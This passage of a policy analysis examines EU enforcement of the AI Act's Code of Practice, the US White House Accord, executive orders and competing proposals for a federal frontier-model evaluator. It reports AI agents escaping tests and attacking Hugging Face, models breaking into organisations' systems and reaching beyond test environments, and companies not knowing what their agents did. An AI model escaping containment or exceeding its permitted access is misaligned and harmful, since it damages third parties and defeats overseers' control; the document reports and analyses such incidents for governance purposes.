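The need for signatures may help explain why the companies had more contact with the chairs than other participants did. Besides the general meetings, the Commission invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. In April 2025 two groups that track corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, alleged that this gave providers privileged access and had weakened the text. They said that civil-society participants in the general meetings, which were held online, could do little more than vote on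 which questions the chairs should answer.

The Commission had justified the workshops by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, and had promised to share the minutes with all participants. The providers' role is a reasonable case for some extra meetings, since only the developers could explain what a given test would involve inside their own systems. But minutes are a weak remedy, because a consumer group can read what a company told the chairs without being able to reply during the meeting.

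Meta and other companies made the opposite complaint, that the chairs had added to the law. Their strongest argument concerned external evaluation. The Act's article on systemic risk requires evaluation but not an outside evaluator, and its preamble treats internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. Google had objected to the drafts on this ground early in 2025, but the Code kept the requirement for external evaluation. The lobbying groups' charge therefore applies more to the shortened list of risks than to the Code as a whole.

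Virkkunen answered the companies by describing the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. This is an odd defence to offer anyone who thinks the companies had too much influence. The finding of adequacy does not settle the companies' complaint either, because it establishes that the Code covers the Act's duties, not whether it adds to them. The better answer is that signing is voluntary, though its strength depends on whether the AI Office accepts other methods in practice. Virkkunen has since told journalists in Lisbon that the Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission holds to that reading, a company that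 stayed out of the Code to avoid outside testing will have gained very little.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct faults or reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which could cost a company far more. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

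Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. A week later, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than thirty companies but did not name them, as Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes. Virkkunen later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty firms had received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

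The safety questions concerned how companies keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request faces no immediate penalty, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can send a second request and that the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one.

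By then the Commission had more urgent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to look into. In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

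The reporting duty has worked unevenly since. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an intrusion that causes no such harm may not qualify. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer than the law on this point because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

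*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This last admission is the most troubling, because companies can report only the incidents they notice.

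It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exempts the escapes. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This position makes practical sense, since an attack harms its victims whether or not the model has been released, but it is a bolder reading of the statute because nobody had placed the prototype on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure of the company's risk assessment during its internal research.

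Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any model provider under the Act.

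### The five questions

Almost anyone with a stake could take part in the drafting, but thirteen appointed experts, and then the Commission and the member states, made the decisions. The Code's democratic authority comes mainly from the Act, which an elected parliament passed. A signatory can withdraw from the Code, but the Act still binds it as long as it sells its models in Europe.

Companies test their own models, outside evaluators repeat some of the work, and the AI Office reviews the reports. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel contributed questions to the requests about the escaped agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Mätzler also mentions new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal incidents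 that a company has not reported. The AI Office may be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Parliament and the member states can amend the Act. In 2026 they postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Code is easier to revise than the Act, but the thousand participants who helped draft it no longer meet. The companies that have to follow the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work on applying it consistently.

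## The White House Accord and other voluntary agreements between government and companies

A company that refuses to sign the European Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal statute to back companies' promises, only a growing number of state laws. Joe Biden in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2026 both relied on such promises, despite their opposite views on regulation.

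### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. Among other things, the companies promised to test new models for dangers before release, with help from outsiders, to protect unreleased weights against theft, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect, and Congress has not passed any.

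Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was about 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had good security without disclosing it, but nobody outside the company could tell.

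The loose wording of the 2023 text also caused problems. Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. The text had no definition of a public release that could settle whether this counted as one.

### The executive order of June 2026

Biden added a legal duty in October 2023, when he ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew one version of Trump's own AI order when technology executives had already assembled for the signing ceremony. A draft had asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump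 Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, and the version that Trump signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) applies only to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. A model that could help somebody engineer a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government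 choose together. The order also explicitly rules out using these provisions to require a licence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot judge how serious these gaps are. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. Secrecy makes sense for the classified test, but it is hard to see why the rules for taking part need the same protection.

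Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order is formally voluntary but creates lasting procedures for reviewing models before release. Congress could later make those procedures compulsory. Developers also know that the government has other ways to pressure them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

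### One page and six signatures

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, were not among the six. Meta signed although it had refused to sign the European Code, which suggests that it expected the Accord to be much less burdensome.

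The accord is one page long. Its core is a promise of four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of that promise. In the first layer, "alignment" means that a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking | Which results oblige the company to stop training or delay a release |
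| Internal team | To check that the controls work and to correct faults | Whether the team is separate from the people who built the controls |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and how often |
| Independent board committee | To receive the reports and ensure that the company corrects faults | Whether anybody outside the company ever reads the reports |

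The clause on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The Accord's provisions for an auditor and a board committee go further than the 2023 commitments, which dealt mainly with testing models and included little about who checks the companies. The Accord is weaker on transparency because it has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to publish reports. It also does not define "frontier model" or set a penalty for violations.

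The Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Financial auditing shows why this matters. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Congress responded by creating a board that registers auditors, sets their standards and inspects their work, and it barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Under the Accord, an AI company can still choose any auditor it likes. California enacted laws in autumn 2026 for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so a standard may come from a state first.

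Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated breaking a public promise, such as a privacy policy, as deception, and it can sue companies that do so. A company that advertised an independent auditor it had never hired would risk a lawsuit. But a promise of "robust" controls is probably too vague for anyone to prove that a company broke it.

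### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal AI policy. His post, which AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reprints, named four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models.

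The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is supposed to consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but it does not need anyone's agreement. AFP notes that Huang of Nvidia, one of the signatories, already advises Trump on AI.

The Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation among the report's subjects. The charter also reportedly covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would be a substantial change because it would replace a voluntary commitment with a legal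 duty. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and the control of models. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton said afterwards the Force had also settled how to put the Accord into practice. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that its duties include coordinating AI prosecutions and acting as the department's contact with the Force.

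The six signatories made more specific promises when they met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. It is also to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. These deadlines make the Accord easier to check, but their order is odd because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably use to judge the controls.

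### Clayton's comparison with finance

Voluntary agreements can be made faster than laws. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act, while the Accord came about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Voluntary standards are also easy to correct, because if a test stops being useful, the signatories can replace it at their next meeting. Another advantage is that they draw directly on the companies' expertise.

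Clayton adds that much of the necessary law already exists. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he cites consumer-protection and product-liability law, rejects a pause in development, and recalls that the United States promoted aviation and aviation safety together. He expects AI oversight to develop through dialogue and has pointed to risk-management models used by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he once chaired.

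The comparison is a better argument for flexible rules than for voluntary ones. The Federal Reserve lets banks choose some of the formulas they use to estimate losses, but it expects each formula to be tested by people who did not write it. These testers resemble the Accord's internal team. However, the Federal Reserve's examiners also have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the Federal Reserve can order changes. The Accord's signatories have not given any official comparable powers.

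From 2004 the SEC ran a programme closer to the Accord, supervising the parent companies of the five largest investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. No statute gave it authority over them, and the banks could leave when they wished. By September 2008 Lehman was bankrupt and Bear Stearns had been sold in a rescue. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month, saying the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He was perhaps too sweeping, since banks under compulsory supervision failed in the same crisis, but the programme is still an awkward precedent for a former SEC chairman to invoke.

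### What happened to a promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell short. This was the best-known pledge of restraint in the industry, but the company dropped it in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

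Anthropic's reasoning is plausible. If the most careful developer stops while the others carry on, frontier development continues under the direction of less careful companies. However, that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The pledge was meant to hold when keeping it became expensive, and the company withdrew it as competition made that more likely. Anthropic did not need the agreement of any regulator, customer or court to make the change.

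Seven months later, the company moved in the other direction when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. The essay proposed that companies admit embedded outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans.

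Musk's agreement is weak evidence of what he will do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he launched xAI to build such a model.

The promise to admit evaluators may last longer than the promise to pause because a company that keeps it can still train and sell its models on schedule. Admitting evaluators also addresses the problem in the 2023 study that nobody outside a company could see whether it had kept its word. An evaluator who works inside the company could notice a cancelled test or an ignored warning long before an annual auditor would. But the company decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement as easily as Anthropic ended its pledge, unless a contract or statute prevents it. Several bills in Congress would put outside evaluation into law.

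### Why the companies can't just agree to slow down

Amodei's second step, industry coordination, could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic may pause its own training for any reason. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would train a larger model before March, they would be limiting what their customers could buy, much as a cartel does. The companies would risk heavy fines, their executives could in principle go to prison, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses.

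An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. An association of American engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition, and told the engineers to take their case to Congress. A closer parallel to AI is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of slowing the arrival of pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them. The companies settled and accepted a ban on such agreements. An agreement between AI companies to delay more capable models would similarly limit competition in developing a technology, though for a better purpose.

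Trump's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their joint purchases of surplus petrol, but the Supreme Court held that only Congress could grant immunity from antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' plan to "meet regularly to establish standards" may itself raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

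Competitors can still usually agree on how to test a model, as long as each decides for itself when to release it. They may also lobby together for a law, so the executives could jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, although agreeing among themselves to slow down would be legally risky.

Anthropic asked US regulators in 2023 for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law permits. Such guidance would help companies share tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour. It is too weak to protect a joint pause, because it describes only what the enforcement agencies intend to do and doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The companies would need an exemption from Congress. During the pandemic in 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers a defence against antitrust claims when they coordinated deliveries. The attorney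 general first had to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose, and officials supervised the work. Smaller AI developers would have good reason to insist on similar conditions, since an exemption broad enough for a safety pause could also let the leading companies hold back a cheaper product.

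## Proposals for a United States federal evaluator of frontier models

In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a federal body to evaluate the most capable models before release. OpenAI also asked Congress for legal certainty so that competing developers could share what they learn about safety. Two members of the House of Representatives released a draft law two days later, and Anthropic published its own plan on 10 June. All three proposals would require outside scrutiny of the largest developers, but they differ on who should carry it out and whether anyone could stop a release.

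### What CAISI can do now

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards and does not regulate companies. Congress has never established CAISI by statute, so a commerce secretary could close it or give it different work.

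CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test a model that is not free to download. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the centre access to their models before and after release. CAISI can recommend changes, but it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anybody.

Its budget has been small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. The House draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter of the draft, says he has been working to secure extra money for CAISI in the 2027 budget (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

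Hiring probably limits a federal evaluator more than computing power does. The standards institute can appoint only 15 technical experts under its special hiring authority. The draft would remove that cap and let CAISI pay experts as much as the vice president earns, a little under $300,000. Senior researchers at frontier companies can earn several times that.

CAISI also needs classified information to judge whether a model would help somebody build a nuclear or biological weapon. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology with the same title as OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) accepts that the government has the intelligence and secure computers. But she finds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using them in model tests do not yet exist in usable form. OpenAI recommends that CAISI get its own classified computing or share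 it with another agency or a commercial provider. For now, the executive order of June 2026 leaves the classified hacking test to the National Security Agency.

### What the states already require

While Congress has debated, three states have passed laws on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed mostly resemble existing industry practice. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

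The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and report on each new model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
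|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The Illinois audit is the first that any state has required of frontier developers, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

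Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and the bill relied on offering certified developers a defence against some lawsuits instead of using a size threshold and fines. The House draft also uses licensed private examiners, but makes them compulsory for large developers and gives the legal protection to the examiners.

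### The three plans compared

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and released it as a discussion draft, which invites comments before anyone formally introduces a bill. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) addresses the federal government in particular but does not specify which agency should evaluate frontier models.

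| | OpenAI | Anthropic | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure | Developers that use more than 10^25 operations and either earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on AI research | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, with audits above $500 million in revenue |
| Main evaluator | CAISI | An independent evaluator that the developer engages | A private auditor licensed by CAISI |
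| When | Before public release | Regularly, starting within six months of the law | Every six months, starting within a year of the law |
| Power to stop a release | None | Several options, including a ban on further releases | None for CAISI, though the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the law |
| State laws | Displaced where they cover the same risks | Displaced only by a federal law at least as strict as the plan | Displaced for three years where they regulate model development |

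OpenAI's plan puts the most weight on government testing. CAISI would examine a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, then recommend improvements. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it could release the model regardless of what CAISI found. Outside auditors would check each year whether the developer was following its own safety framework. OpenAI's main worry for the coming decade is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants CAISI to find ways to measure this.

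OpenAI writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, yet under this plan each lab would decide whether to release its own models. OpenAI can fairly reply that elected governments should set the rules and leave companies to apply them. But a rule that lets a company ignore an adverse finding does little to control the pace.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which must all meet binding safety rules (Quartz, 2026). Khan describes Anthropic's plan as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with a power to block or reverse releases. The framework itself is more tentative. It says there should ultimately be some way to block or deter dangerous models, but it offers a range of options and allows governments to start with a lighter one. Also, an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers,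 whereas a developer under Anthropic's plan could release a model without asking permission.

The agency would act if a company had skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing further covered models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

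Under the House draft, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an "acceptable" level, defined as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its risks. The draft has no compulsory government test before release. Its definition could allow more risk from a model expected to speed up cancer research than from one that writes advertisements. This may be sensible in principle, but there is no agreed method for weighing possible cures against a small chance of an epidemic.

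The draft's penalties are also limited. A large developer could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing an audit or withholding records from the auditor, but not for failing to make the changes an auditor recommends. It only has to report what action it has taken, "if any". CAISI's regulations could make some corrections compulsory, so the strength of the law would depend heavily on rules that CAISI's director has yet to write.

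The public would learn least under this draft, which would send audit reports only to CAISI and to state attorneys general who ask for them. Everyone else would get summaries that combine the findings. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say where it disagrees.

### Who should be able to stop a release

Khan says OpenAI made a legitimate choice in refusing to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. An official with a veto could hold up a model because the company had criticised the president or because a competitor had better connections. Because tests are unreliable, even an honest agency would sometimes block a harmless model.

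For the worst risks, though, publishing a warning and paying damages later are poor substitutes for a veto, because a court cannot undo an epidemic that a model helped someone start. Khan considers this the weakest part of OpenAI's design.

Anthropic suggests several ways to limit the abuse of a veto. The agency might have to sue before imposing a remedy, with faster procedures in an emergency. It would have to treat models of equal ability alike. Under another option, it could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would make the choice of evaluator decisive. If the agency's biologists thought a model could help design a virus and the developer's evaluator found no significant danger, the agency could question the evaluator's competence or independence, or whether it had enough time and access, but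 couldn't act on its own scientists' judgement.

A company would then have good reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic proposes that officials rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in important cases. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund. The House draft would address the same problem by requiring CAISI to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor loses its independence or has approved models that turn out to be inadequately safe.

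The draft would shield licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had examined. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Auditors might not take the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt a small firm. But it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

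### Missing measures and undefined terms

Khan's broader criticism of OpenAI's plan is that its duties depend on measures that don't yet exist. Scientists have no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even tests for hacking and biological weapons lack agreed methods. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measures with the companies. Khan accepts that the companies must contribute, because they have much of the expertise. But she thinks the public body should publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say, because otherwise a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own definition of danger.

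The terminology is also unsettled. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although duties to evaluate models, protections for whistleblowers and liability all refer to it. Khan cites cybersecurity as a warning. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

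The House draft is more precise about catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. Incidents are harder to define well. The draft would count any "loss of control" of a model and any failure of a safeguard, which might include every time a user tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question. Anthropic's definition is narrower and generally counts a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would very probably have been reportable under the House draft, but perhaps not under Anthropic's plan.

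All three plans also assume that enough qualified outsiders exist to examine frontier developers, or soon will. Khan questions whether the United States needs a new private profession for this. The government relies on private assessors to check the cloud-computing services that federal agencies use because there are too many for officials to inspect. But there are only about five frontier developers, so CAISI could assess them itself, with no payment between the examiner and the company. Under Anthropic's plan, a government evaluator could eventually replace the private ones.

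### Forty models and four teams

Under OpenAI's plan, a law would set a deadline for each CAISI evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this would weaken the requirement most at CAISI's busiest times.

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, and CAISI has four teams that each need six weeks per model. One team can complete 52 ÷ 6, or about 8.7, evaluations a year, so four teams can complete about 35. Even if the teams worked all year without a break between models, at least five of the 40 would reach the public unevaluated. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest staff shortage can leave some models unevaluated every year. A fifth team would raise the total to about 43, enough to cover all 40 models if the teams had little downtime.

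Companies do not release models at an even pace, however. If ten models came in during the same two weeks and the law allowed eight weeks for each, four teams could complete only four evaluations in time. The other six models could go on sale without an evaluation. A company that knew about the queue might time its submission to avoid being evaluated.

OpenAI partly anticipates the problem by saying that compulsory evaluations should begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. But capacity that is sufficient in the first year may be too small by the third. OpenAI also proposes thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. These would shorten the queue, but if they were set too high, important changes would go unevaluated.

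Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. With six more weeks, the four teams in the example could evaluate eight of the ten models before any deadline expired. Similarly, American merger law normally lets two companies merge if officials do nothing for 30 days, but officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, and they can sue to stop the deal. An extension would occasionally delay a useful model, but this seems acceptable when the delay is short and the model is among the most capable in the world.

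The House draft avoids such a queue by scheduling audits at fixed intervals, but the length of those intervals is a weakness. A developer could release a model the day after an audit and wait almost six months for the next. The auditor would have to alert CAISI within seven days of determining that a new model had invalidated its earlier findings, but it would first have to notice the change.

### When state law would stop applying

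OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states try out rules and Congress then adopts the successful ones for the whole country. A single federal law would spare companies the cost of following different rules in each state, but it would also displace state laws on the same risks, which is called preemption. Khan is concerned that preemption could come before the federal system is ready, because Congress can cancel state laws with one sentence while CAISI may need years to develop tests and certify assessors. OpenAI writes that preemption should come with a comprehensive federal framework "in place", but it does not say how to decide when that condition is met.

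The House draft could create this gap. States would lose the power to enforce laws that specifically regulate model development as soon as the Act took effect. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI in its new form and another three months to appoint a director. The director would then have about seven months to write the licensing rules, consider public comments and license the first auditors before the audits fell due. The ordinary EPA rules in Coglianese's comparison took 1,108 days on average, slightly longer than the three years after which the audit requirement would expire.

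In the meantime, companies would still have to publish a report when they released a new model, and people could still sue under state common law. But the full safety framework would not be due for a year. In Illinois, the annual audit required by state law would no longer apply, and its replacement would not yet exist.

The development of a model is also hard to separate from its use. The draft would keep state laws on how companies deploy AI. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably remain in force, but a rule that forced the company to change how it trained the model is a less clear case.

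Anthropic's proposal would preempt much less, displacing state law only for functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Courts would resolve doubts in favour of the states, and following the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless Congress passed a rigorous federal one. Congress could close the gap in the House draft by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

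### Congress after the November elections

Preemption of state AI laws has been the hardest part to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill with preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

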